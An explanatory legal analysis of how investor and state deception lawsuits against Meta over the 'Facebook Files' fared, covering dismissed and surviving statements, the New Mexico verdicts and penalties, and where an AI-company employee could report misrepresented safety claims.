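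Commentators in 2021 would not have predicted this pattern. Former SEC lawyers had thought Haugen's complaint about user numbers was her strongest, but the investors lost on all four statements about them. They also lost on 14 of the 16 statements about cross-check, the separate track for high-profile accounts, where the leaked documents seemed to contradict Facebook most directly. The investors did best by far on the statements about teenagers, although the surveys behind those claims were weak evidence of harm.

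### Puffery and opinion

Opinion and puffery account for only a handful of the failures, though Langevoort had expected them to be the main obstacles. Meta argued that 13 statements were puffery, and the judge agreed about three. One was "We're taking significant steps to fight the spread of misinformation." The judge wanted a "specific and testable characteristic" of Meta's platform, and nobody can measure whether a step is significant. The same announcement included a testable claim that Meta had trained its software to find suspect content about COVID-19 and vaccines in 19 languages, but the investors offered no facts to show that this was false.

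A passage that mixes goals with factual statements can still support a legal claim. Meta had said it strove to "enforce our policies evenly", which is only a goal. But it had also said that it removed all content that broke its rules and that it held everyone to the same rules. The judge refused to treat those statements as puffery because they were verifiable.

To challenge an opinion, investors have to show both that it was wrong and that the speaker did not believe it. David Wehner, then Meta's chief financial officer, used the phrase "I think more than anyone else in the industry" to describe Meta's investment in safety and security. The investors' challenge failed because they had no facts about other companies' efforts or about Wehner's beliefs. Their challenges to two other remarks failed in the same way. Zuckerberg had said that the 2018 change to ranking was a success, and Adam Mosseri,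 the head of Instagram, had said that well-being was hard to measure and "a bit subjective".

Flat denials got less protection. One statement called it "simply false" that Facebook amplifies ideas people disagree with, and the judge treated this as a factual assertion, though the claim over it later failed for lack of good documents. An internal document won't help if no observation could prove the company's statement false, so an insider can check for this before copying anything.

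### Documents with no author or date

About a third of the statements that failed did so only because of how the investors described their documents. The material on cross-check had looked damning. A 2019 audit found that at least 45 teams were involved in exempting accounts. Staff who did an internal review concluded that the company was "not actually doing what we say we do publicly". By 2020 at least 5.8 million users were on the list, several times the number in Haugen's complaint.

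The judge found this insufficient. The investors had taken selected quotations from a newspaper and did not allege who wrote the documents, who received them or what else was in them. Meta's lawyers, in *Defendants' Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2023), had called the documents "largely unsourced and unattributed" and accused the investors of turning "ordinary internal business debates" into fraud. The lawyers have a point, since one analyst's sentence is not necessarily what the company believed. But the objection was also convenient for Meta, which could find out who had written the documents far more easily than the investors could.

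Two statements about cross-check survived because the investors had a second source with a known author. Meta had maintained that cross-check applied only in limited, newsworthy cases. In October 2021 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, published a report acknowledging that it was misleading to describe cross-check as covering a "small number of decisions", and indicating that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming". The judge found this report sufficient when combined with internal documents from 2019 and 2020 that had been insufficient on their own. An anonymous extract can therefore have some value as evidence once a named body has confirmed its substance.

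The main weakness in the investors' hate speech claim was an undated document. Meta had stated, "Today we proactively detect about 97% of hate speech content we remove." The investors cited an internal breakdown in which users reported 98% of the hate speech and Meta caught 2% itself. Unlike the other leaked figures on hate speech, this one appears to use the same measure as Meta's public claim, and the two figures could hardly both be true of the same time and place. But the investors did not allege who made the breakdown, when they made it or what data it covered. Facebook's published rate was far lower in 2017, so an early breakdown could show a very low rate without contradicting the 97%, as could one covering a single country.

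Some documents had a date but were too old. The investors cited internal research from 2017 to 2019, including a report titled "What is Collateral damage?", in which staff concluded that Facebook's algorithm made harmful content spread. The judge held that these reports did not show that Meta's statements were false when it made them in 2021. That rule is sensible for software that engineers constantly adjust, but the judge did not apply it evenly. Some of the research on Instagram also dated from 2019, and its age did not count against it.

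### Findings that did not contradict the words used

Two of the investors' claims failed because the research they cited, even if reliable, concerned a different subject from the statement they challenged. When an interviewer asked Mosseri whether social media was good for children under 13, he replied that there was "little existing research". The investors pointed to Meta's research on teenagers, but they could not show that the company had any on younger children. Mosseri also called concerns about Facebook's effect on well-being "likely overblown", but the research the investors cited against this was about Instagram.

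Many of the 23 statements about the algorithm and content moderation described Meta's efforts, while the leaked documents reported the results. In a report from March 2021, staff estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it". Meta had publicly said that it removed 31.5 million pieces of hate speech from Facebook in one quarter and that the prevalence of hate speech was falling. As with the proactive rate, these figures can all be true, and the judge found no contradiction.

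The judge's ruling was less convincing on Meta's advice to shareholders that a proposal for further steps against such content was "unnecessary and not beneficial". The judge dismissed this claim in a group of nine without discussing its wording, although the March 2021 report was directly relevant to whether further steps were needed.

The claims over user numbers failed because the investors could not connect a small sample with a worldwide total. Facebook reported 2.85 billion monthly users in March 2021, up 10% on the year before. It estimated that duplicates made up about 11% of monthly users and warned that the true number might "vary significantly". Against this the investors set the leaked sample of new accounts, which came from an internal presentation that spring. Suppose its range for duplicates, 32–56%, applied to the whole of the year's increase, which was about 260 million users:

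- With 32% duplicates, the increase is about 176 million people, and growth is 6.8%.
- With 56% duplicates, it is about 114 million people, and growth is 4.4%.

An investor would want to know if growth was half the advertised rate, but the calculation assumes that the sample was typical and that the net increase resembled the new sign-ups. The investors did not allege that Meta ever extrapolated from the sample. The judge also noted that Rule 10b-5 forbids misleading statements but doesn't require complete ones. An earlier case against Twitter got further because Twitter had admitted that daily users were falling as a proportion of monthly users, and confidential witnesses supported the investors' allegations.

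An internal memo from May 2021 gave the Meta investors better evidence than the presentation. It said that the number of Americans in their 20s who appeared to use Facebook every month often exceeded the number of Americans of that age, and it described the active user numbers as "less trustable". The memo was about the published measure itself, so the investors did not need to extrapolate from new accounts. The judge mentioned the memo but did not analyse it.

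### Why the Instagram statements fared better

The best-known surviving statement is Mosseri's answer to a question about the mental health of teenage girls, in which he described the research findings as "bi-directional, so small effects positive and small effects negative but it's quite small". Meta argued that this was opinion. The judge treated it as a statement of fact because Mosseri had reported what research found without qualifying it with words like "I think" or "I believe". The investors had cited extensive internal research on harm to teenagers, so they had adequately alleged that the answer was false or misleading.

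Meta argued that the investors had cherry-picked its research and that their own complaint mentioned outside studies showing benefits. The judge replied that those studies were about social media in general, not Instagram.

This claim may be harder to win at trial. In Instagram's November 2019 survey, some girls with body image issues felt that the platform helped and others felt that it hurt, so the findings were indeed mixed. The word "small" is more doubtful. It is also unclear which research Mosseri meant. In considering what Mosseri knew, the judge noted that he had referred to outside research when answering questions about children. If he meant outside research here too, Meta's internal findings do not directly contradict him.

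The challenge to a second statement, that research showed teenage girls saying Instagram helped their mental health, survived for the same reason. Two more statements concerned Meta's work with outside experts on well-being and child safety. Meta had convened these experts, but the investors alleged it had already concluded that its proposed measures did not improve well-being and that promoting them "could make them look good". The judge accepted that this could make the statements misleading even if they were literally true.

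The other eight statements survived largely because Meta argued badly. Three were commitments to safety, including "We remove content that encourages suicide or self-injury on Facebook and Instagram" and a promise that "we never compromise on their privacy and safety". The investors alleged that these statements left out what Meta knew about severe harm to teenagers, and Meta cited no authority to show why that allegation was inadequate. Meta also called the statements too general but offered no analysis, so the judge declined to consider the point. Meta contested the remaining five only in a footnote, and the judge does not address arguments made in footnotes. The promise never to compromise looks very much like puffery, and Meta might well have defeated it with a short argument.

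Setting those eight aside, only six of the 60 statements survived a properly argued challenge, four about Instagram and two about cross-check. Six is a better measure than 14 of how well the leaked evidence supported the investors' claims.

The Instagram evidence was also better than the rest in some respects. The investors could cite specific studies and percentages from several years of research. Facebook had published some of the slides itself, although the judge did not give this as a reason.

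### What each executive knew

The investors sued 11 executives as well as the company. For each executive, they had to allege facts that made scienter at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The judge considered scienter only for the statements about cross-check and Instagram that had already survived, and kept four executives in the case.

| Executive | What the investors alleged about knowledge | Result |
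|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Took part in cross-check decisions; testified to Congress about research he had seen | Stays in, on both subjects |
| Nick Clegg, president of global affairs | Took part in cross-check decisions, according to Zuckerberg; oversaw policy in this area | Stays in, on cross-check |
| Antigone Davis, head of safety | Testified to a Senate committee about Meta's internal research | Stays in, on Instagram |
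| Karina Newton, Instagram's head of public policy | Publicly disputed how the Journal had presented the research | Stays in, on Instagram |
| Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram | Referred to outside research when answering questions | Dismissed |
| Pavni Diwanji, a vice president working on youth products | Wrote a blog post about convening experts | Dismissed |
| Monika Bickert, head of content policy, and Andy Stone, communications director | Belonged to the public policy team and spoke about the rules | Dismissed |
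| David Wehner, Guy Rosen and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist | Nothing specific about the surviving statements | Dismissed |

The judge found that access to the research was not enough to show what Meta's executives knew. The investors alleged that any Meta employee could read the research, that "top executives" had reviewed some of it, and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it. But they did not identify those executives or say what the research the executives reviewed contained. The judge also rejected the argument that everyone at the top must have known because content enforcement was central to the business. Alleging a desire to protect profits did not help the investors either, since nearly every company has that motive.

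If an executive publicly addresses a specific issue or set of data, particularly in a government inquiry, a court may infer that the executive had seen the relevant information. In the investors' lawsuit, Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress about research therefore helped to show what he knew, whereas in Haugen's complaint about teenagers his testimony was the alleged misstatement.

This reasoning led to some odd results. The claim over "bi-directional" continues against Meta, Zuckerberg, Newton and Davis but not against Mosseri, who said it. Newton's criticism of the Journal seems to come from a blog post that the judge had already ruled out as a misstatement, partly because Meta published it after the newspaper had revealed the research. Commenting on a document once it is in the news is poor evidence of having read it months earlier. The approach also gives executives a reason to avoid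 discussing their company's research in public, because those who discuss it are easier to sue than those who stay vague.

### The audience and the share price

The investors' challenge to one statement about cross-check failed partly because Meta had made the statement to its Oversight Board. Answering the Board's questions, Meta wrote that it had "never had a general rule that is more permissive" for political leaders' posts. The judge agreed that this was specific enough to check. But the statement also had to be made "in a manner reasonably calculated to influence the investing public", and the investors had not alleged that an answer to the Board met that test. They also failed to allege who at Meta gave the answer and when.

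Meta also raised this objection to blog posts, interviews and Mosseri's posts on his personal Instagram account. The judge rejected it because investors may well pay attention to them. The limit therefore applies to answers a company gives privately to an overseer, even if they are plainly false. State consumer protection law, which attorneys general have used against Meta, has looser tests.

The investors also had to connect the misstatements to a loss. For the statements about cross-check, they alleged that Meta's shares fell after disclosures on 13, 21 and 28 September and 21 October 2021. For those about Instagram, they alleged that the shares fell nearly $13 after disclosures on 14 and 28 September, and a further $16.78 after Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October. Meta replied that the information about cross-check was not new because it had already discussed the system publicly.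 The judge left that question for later and accepted the alleged losses as plausible.

Shareholders put their total losses at more than $100 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Meta must face claims that it misled the public*. They later argued that the revelations wiped out more than 14% of the stock's value, as MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025) reported. Proving that the revelations caused these losses will be harder, because Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also went down worldwide for about six hours on 4 October, the first trading day after Haugen's interview. Any estimate will have to separate the effect of the outage from that of the interview.

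### What an insider would need to preserve

To make a document quoted in a newspaper useful in court, the investors also needed to know its date, author and recipients, and what the rest of it said.

The document's date has to be close to that of the public statement, or the insider needs evidence that its findings still held, such as a later update or an email in which staff rely on the old figure. The author's name and job help show whether the document is a research team's conclusion or one employee's complaint. The whole document shows what the researchers counted, in which countries and with what caveats, and whether the insider cherry-picked from it.

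The hardest thing to establish is who received a document. A report that any employee could open proves little about what an executive knew, while a calendar invitation, a covering email or a comment in the executive's name would prove much more. The ideal record is probably a briefing note that staff wrote for the speaker just before the speech or testimony, since it would show the date, the subject and what the speaker knew. For figures like those on duplicate accounts, an insider should also look for any internal calculation that applies the sample to the published total.

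Copying more documents also increases the legal risk to the person who copies them. An insider who goes to a regulator may be able to copy less, because an agency with investigative powers can demand the originals. A precise note of a document's title, author, date and location may be enough for the agency to find it. The 1995 Act's pleading rules apply to private investors, not to the SEC.

### The case since the ruling

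After the ruling, the investors gained access to Meta's records and could question witnesses. In December 2025 they asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of all shareholders who bought from 27 April to 21 October 2021. On 13 February 2026 they filed a new complaint. Meta told its investors that this complaint repeats the claims about content enforcement and young users, revives the dismissed claims about its algorithms, and adds new ones about encryption and age verification. Meta moved to dismiss the complaint on 30 March.

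The investors responded in May, arguing that they had fixed the defects in the earlier version of their complaint, according to MLex's *Investors defend US complaint against Meta over 'Facebook Files'* (2026). They cited 18 sworn depositions and accused Meta of relying on six cherry-picked internal documents while ignoring 270 others. Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* lists the case as ongoing and Meta's motion as undecided.

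The new evidence could revive claims that failed because an author or a date was missing. It will help less with claims in which Meta described its efforts and the documents were about its results, unless the investors have also found records showing that Meta misdescribed those efforts.

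## State deception cases against Meta

The investors had to show that Meta misled people who bought its shares and that those people lost money. State attorneys general can sue over many of the same statements without showing either, by bringing deception claims, which allege that a company misled the public in violation of consumer protection law. In August 2026 Meta settled a large group of these claims, along with others about children's safety, for about $17 billion. Two months later a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case.

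### How deception differs from securities fraud

Deception claims concern statements that could mislead consumers, so the statements that count differ from those in an investor suit. The investors lost their claim over an answer Meta gave its Oversight Board because they had not alleged that Meta meant it to influence the market. A state might still use such an answer if it could mislead Facebook users, although most states' laws require some connection with trade or commerce.

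State rules on intent are looser than the scienter test, but they vary. The attorneys general argue that in some states a statement is deceptive if it tends to mislead people, whatever the speaker believed. Meta counts 13 states whose laws include some knowledge requirement, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

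Investors recover their losses from the misstatement, whereas a state can collect a penalty for each violation. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices, allows up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The total therefore depends heavily on how violations are counted. If a company tells 1,000 people the same lie, the maximum could be $5,000 if that counts as one violation, or $5 million if each person told counts as a separate one.

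### Why Section 230 protects products more than statements

If a state alleges that Instagram's recommendations made a girl ill, a court has to ask whether the state is penalising Meta for publishing other people's photographs and videos, which Section 230 generally forbids. A claim based on the head of Instagram telling Congress that the app isn't addictive doesn't raise that question, because the words are the company's own. National Law Review identifies this as one of the most significant features of New Mexico's child safety case, which the state brought under consumer protection law.

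In a lawsuit by 29 states, a federal judge used Section 230 to limit the design claims to those about filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's option of running multiple accounts. Meta later raised seven arguments against the lawsuit's deception claims, and Section 230 was not one of them.

The restriction also makes injury harder to prove. A state that can sue over appearance filters, but not over most of what a girl sees on Instagram, has to separate the filters' harm from the harm caused by everything else. Meta argued that the 29 states had failed to do this, but the judge did not accept that as a reason to avoid a trial.

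State courts may be less favourable to platforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which won an August 2026 judgment about the design of Meta's products, described it as the first to reject the company's Section 230 defence. Meta has said it will appeal against the verdict in the first phase of the case.

### The federal order of 29 June 2026

The 29 states alleged that Meta had built features it knew were harmful to young users and had misled the public about the harm. Before the trial, Meta asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no real dispute for a jury to settle. The judge, who had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the states, refused on 29 June 2026.

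The states had put forward more than 100 statements, but neither they nor Meta had given the judge a list. Meta argued that 95 of the statements were unrelated to commerce and that 62 were puffery, but at a hearing in April its lawyers could not say which ones. One statement that needed a jury was enough to defeat Meta's request. The judge declined to rule on individual statements and ordered the states to identify them before the trial.

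The judge also insisted on reading each statement as part of an alleged scheme, whereas the judge in the investors' lawsuit had tested 60 statements separately. Reading them together helped the states reach trial, but it makes the order poor evidence that any particular statement was false.

The order does discuss several denials that Meta's products are addictive. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Mosseri told Congress in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Davis, the head of safety, told Congress the same year, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." When a senator then asked whether Meta's business model depended on holding more eyeballs for longer, Davis replied that this "is not actually how we build our products".

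Meta's internal documents differ sharply from these denials. In a 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being, researchers reported that "addiction is common on IG [Instagram]" and that older teenage girls were the most likely to experience it. One employee worried that trying to increase visits "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". According to another document, the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase use.

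How strongly these documents contradict the denials depends on how each denial was worded. Mosseri was talking about research, and the 2019 presentation was Meta's own research, so the two concern the same subject. Davis's disagreement with the word "addictive" is closer to an opinion. Davis's reply to the senator is the most open to contradiction, because it described how Meta builds its products. Meta's company goals included raising time spent by 12%, although the order gives no date for them. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 presentation in which Meta staff drew arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". This shows that they knew before the testimony how a design choice affected time spent, but not that they made the choice for that reason.

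Some of the states' evidence is too recent to show what the speakers knew when they testified in 2021. In a 2023 presentation, for example, 56% of the teenage Instagram users surveyed said it was difficult to manage their time on social media. The figure is still somewhat relevant to whether the speakers' denials were true.

Unlike the investors, the states had evidence of what Meta knew, including evidence about Mosseri. By 2026 the states had finished discovery, in which each side hands over documents and questions witnesses under oath. They found a 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, that gave statistics on problematic use and cited "increasing scientific evidence" of Facebook's negative effect on well-being. They also had an email in which Davis mentioned "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction". Zuckerberg answered yes under oath when asked whether Meta knew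 that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

Zuckerberg admitted less than his answer seems to suggest. According to one Meta document, researchers define problematic use as a reported lack of control that people perceive as harming their lives. People report this themselves, as in the Instagram surveys, and can do so without meeting a doctor's definition of addiction. But the judge declined to separate problematic use from addiction because Meta's own documents used the terms interchangeably.

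The judge rejected all seven of Meta's defences to the deception claims.

| Meta's defence | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The denials were true, because the standard diagnostic manuals do not list "social media addiction" | The denials did not mention a diagnosis. A jury could take them to mean that Meta does not design its apps to cause compulsive use |
| The speakers did not know the denials were false, since the science is unsettled and other employees' beliefs were not theirs | Emails suggest that Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis may each have known |
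| The states have no surveys showing that consumers would be misled | If Meta did design its apps to be addictive, the denials are misleading on their face |
| The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects people petitioning the government, covers statements to Congress and a British coroner | Meta also spread these statements to the public, and repeating a statement to Congress does not protect it |
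| 95 statements had no connection with commerce | Users exchange their data for the use of the apps, and the press reports earnings calls to consumers. Meta could argue the point at trial |
| The First Amendment protects four statements as opinions | It does not protect misleading commercial speech, and whether these statements were commercial was a question for trial |
| 62 statements were puffery | Some may be, but together they could form part of a deceptive scheme, and Meta had offered no new argument |

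Most of these answers mean only that a jury had to decide. The answer on *Noerr-Pennington* is more useful to insiders, because testimony to Congress gives them an exact quotation, a named speaker and a date. The states overcame the doctrine with internal documents about publicity, which an insider who kept only the research would not have had. These documents included plans to change parents' attitudes through "policy elites".

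### The August trial and settlement

Opening statements were due in Oakland on 18 August, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Meta settled one week into the trial. The deal covers claims by 51 states and territories, compared with the 29 in the lawsuit, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Meta Endorses $17B Deal to End Child Safety Suit Against Instagram, Facebook* (2026). The Associated Press report *Jury* (Schuettler, 2026) put the amount at up to $18 billion and named New Mexico and Florida as the only states that did not sign. Florida considered the deal too lenient.

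The 130-page agreement also covers the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which has little to do with children. In return for about $459 million, most of the attorneys general released Meta from future claims over the firm, which had obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. The $459 million figure comes from *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026).

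Neither Hendrix nor Schuettler reports that Meta admitted wrongdoing. The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether any of the 100 or more statements was deceptive. It also resolved the claims about addictive design, so nobody can tell how much of the $17 billion Meta paid to settle the deception claims.

### New Mexico's verdict on privacy and content moderation

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 over its statements about privacy and harmful content, and took the case to trial in Santa Fe on 8 September 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. On 25 September they found 26 of 29 public statements wilfully deceptive, according to Hendrix, whose account draws on the verdict form.

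Schuettler gives the number of statements as 34, but that is the number of questions on the form. Hendricks (2026) reported in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, for the New Mexico Political Report, that the jury sided with the state on 31 of the questions. Probably 29 questions concerned statements and the other five asked whether Meta had committed an unconscionable practice, which means exploiting people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. The jury found such a practice in all five of the case's categories, which would leave 26 findings against Meta about statements.

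News reports also conflict over content moderation. Schuettler wrote that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. On its own, that sentence suggests that the jury cleared Meta of everything except the privacy claims, and it did not. Hendricks reports wilful violations in every category:

- users' control of their data
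- misinformation
- hate speech
- equal enforcement of the rules
- the investigation Facebook promised after the Cambridge Analytica scandal

Hendrix likewise lists hate speech, violence and misinformation among the subjects on which the jury found deception. Only nine of the 26 deceptive statements concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica. Schuettler was probably describing one or more of the three statements on which the state lost. In October, the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) summarised the verdict as covering both privacy and content moderation.

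Most of the claims about cross-check in the investors' lawsuit failed, largely for lack of documents with a known author. New Mexico's lawyer, Randi McGinn, however, could question Zuckerberg about the system under oath. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that he "strenuously disputed" that the list of favoured users undercut Facebook's public promises to remove violating content without exception. The jury still found wilful violations in the equal enforcement category.

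Some of the jury's findings are hard to interpret because a verdict form records answers without reasons. Hendricks reports that jurors did not believe Zuckerberg's 2010 assurance, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." In the Cambridge Analytica episode, the consulting firm bought data collected through an outside party's personality quiz, and Facebook itself did not sell it. The jurors may have considered the promise misleading because Facebook let outsiders take the data, or they may have relied on other evidence.

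Facebook argued that the state's evidence was outdated and that five years of investigation had turned up only one other data breach. It also said that it removes 99% of the content that violates its standards, though this figure may be another proactive rate.

After the verdict, Meta's spokesman Alex Burgos said the company disagreed and had "a First Amendment right to manage those platforms" as it thought best. The First Amendment may well protect Meta's decisions about which posts to remove, but it is a weaker defense against this verdict, which concerned whether Meta had described those decisions honestly.

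### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

The jury multiplied each deceptive statement by a number of people. According to Hendrix, the number depended on where the statement had appeared:

- Major news outlets: 11 statements × 2,100,000 = 23,100,000
- Company channels, such as Facebook's newsroom and earnings calls: 15 statements × 1,386,648 = 20,799,720
- Total: 43,899,720 violations

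The larger multiplier is roughly New Mexico's population, and the smaller one is an estimate of how many people in the state used Facebook in 2020. The jury therefore counted one violation per resident for each of the 11 statements in the news. The total does not depend on how many people read or believed the statements.

At $5,000 each, the violations would have cost Meta $219.5 billion. If the jury had counted each statement once, the maximum would have been $130,000. The finding of deception is the same under either count, so the size of the penalty is almost no guide to how false the statements were.

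On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $570 per violation or nearly $12,000 per New Mexico resident. He wrote that the state was entitled to closer to $220 billion, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). In the ruling he described Meta's falsehoods as "systematically broadcast" (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The penalty is the largest fine Meta has received, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

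The other states now appear to have settled their Cambridge Analytica claims cheaply. More than 18.1 million of the violations in New Mexico's case, about 41%, concerned that scandal, and 41% of the penalty is roughly $10 billion. Most of the other states together accepted $459 million. Before the judge set the penalty, Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation at Stanford, told Hendrix that the verdict suggested Florida's attorney general might have been right to accuse the others of settling for too little.

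The comparison will change if Meta wins on appeal, as it says it expects to (The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026)). The method of counting seems the easiest part of the judgment to attack, because an appeal court could accept all 26 findings and still cut the penalty drastically. But waiting is risky for Meta because the debt grows by 15% a year, or $3.75 billion in the first year, and Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, has said an appeal could take two or three years.

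### Trials over injury

Two other cases against Meta in 2026 were about whether its products had hurt people. In one, a plaintiff known as K.G.M. sued over the effects of Instagram. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) of 25 March, the jury found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The jury also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors.

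Meta had disputed causation, blaming the plaintiff's upbringing rather than its apps, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg stood by his earlier statement that science had not proved that social media harms mental health. The verdict does not settle that question, because the jury was deciding about one person and a substantial factor can be one cause among several.

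New Mexico's child safety case, filed in 2023, is a better comparison because the court tried deception and injury separately. From 2 February to 24 March, a jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about risks on its platforms and taken unconscionable advantage of them. From 4 to 22 May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, here meaning harm to the community as a whole.

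| Case | What the claimant had to prove | Finding | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico privacy and content case | Wilful deception of the public | 26 of 29 statements deceptive | $25 billion penalty |
| New Mexico child safety case, first phase | Deceptive and unconscionable practices towards young users | 75,000 violations | $375 million penalty |
| New Mexico child safety case, second phase | Widespread harm to the community | Harm to a significant number of people | $567 million fund to reduce the harm |
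| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Negligence that was a substantial factor in one person's injury | Yes | Depends on one person's injury |

The claimants won every time, so these results do not show that deception is easier to prove than injury. Different juries heard different evidence under different laws, and lawyers had presumably chosen strong cases to take to trial. In the child safety case, the deception phase lasted seven weeks and the injury phase lasted three, although the judge in the injury phase could also draw on what the jury had already heard.

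The sums are even harder to compare. Both New Mexico penalties came from the same Act, but the juries counted violations differently. In the child safety case, the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. According to Quartz, the state wanted them to use 208,000, the number of monthly teenage users, for each type of violation. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, that produces the roughly $2.1 billion the state asked for. The jury chose 37,500 for each of two types (MLex), or 18% of the teenagers, and imposed the maximum for each violation.

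This instruction added a question of causation to a deception claim, because jurors had to estimate what teenagers would have done if they had known the truth. They did not have to find that Instagram had made anyone ill. If they had counted the whole population, as the jury in the privacy case did, one deceptive statement could have cost Meta $10.5 billion.

In the injury phase, Biedscheid heard from an epidemiologist, psychiatrists and experts on child abuse. He found that persistent sadness or hopelessness among New Mexico's older school pupils was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and that the adolescent suicide rate was 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. These trends show that young people were doing worse, but not why. In his findings, the judge also mentioned genes, family, poverty and neighbourhood violence as influences on mental health. He concluded that problematic social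 media use was one cause of the crisis, relying also on a warning from the US Surgeon General and on psychiatrists' testimony.

The evidence on sexual exploitation required less inference than the surveys about body image because it linked a particular feature to a particular danger, which the surveys could not do. Meta found in June 2019 tests that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that a feature suggesting people to connect with was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later worked there as a consultant, testified that a system so good at matching people with their interests would do the same for someone interested in little girls.

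The same records could also support a misstatement claim over Meta's assurances to parents, so an insider who preserves a document may not know which type of claim a lawyer will need it for.

The cases also led to different remedies. Torrez said civil penalties like the one in the privacy case go into a fund for New Mexico's schools, and residents can still bring their own claims. In the child safety case, Biedscheid ordered age verification and time limits on Meta's platforms, with five years of court supervision.

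## Where an AI employee can take such a complaint

An employee who believes an AI company has misrepresented its safety can go to several authorities, and the right one depends mostly on who received the statement. The SEC protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general protect consumers. Some newer AI laws cover statements about catastrophic risk no matter who received them.

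| Authority | What the statement must concern | State of mind | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | The purchase or sale of securities, in a listed or private company | Scienter under Rule 10b-5; carelessness is enough for some charges | Protection for reports to the SEC, and possibly an award |
| FTC | Something that matters to consumers | No intent needed | No award |
| State attorneys general, under consumer law | Consumers, usually with a link to commerce | Varies by state | Varies by state |
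| California's attorney general, under the AI law SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or compliance with a safety framework | No intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Protection for some staff, but no award |
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Information a company supplies to the Commission | Negligence is enough | Protection under EU whistleblower law |

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices in commerce. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affected the consumer's choice. An assurance that a chatbot is safe for teenagers fits that standard, but a promise to test whether a model helps with biological weapons fits it less well, since most customers would probably buy the same subscription without the promise. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but a state often can. California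 has sued OpenAI. State attorneys general also supervise charities, so they have some say over OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls.

### Private companies and public offerings

Rule 10b-5 covers any purchase or sale of securities, so a private company can break it too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. An AI company that gives private investors a false account of its safety testing risks similar charges. Outsiders rarely see what a private company tells its investors, so an insider may be one of the few people with both the statement and the internal record. Private investors who sue also have to show that they relied on the statement themselves, because there is no public share price for it to distort.

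To go public, a company has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes its business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from the company over a material misstatement in the S-1 without proving scienter, which is roughly an intent to deceive. The need to prove scienter kept most of the executives out of the investors' case against Meta.

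Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. Euronews reported that the company's shares began trading on 19 November (*Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and CBS News reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quoted the company as saying that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. A company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Until then, outsiders can't compare the drafts with internal records. But an employee who has seen a false passage in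 a draft could report it while SEC staff are still reviewing the document.

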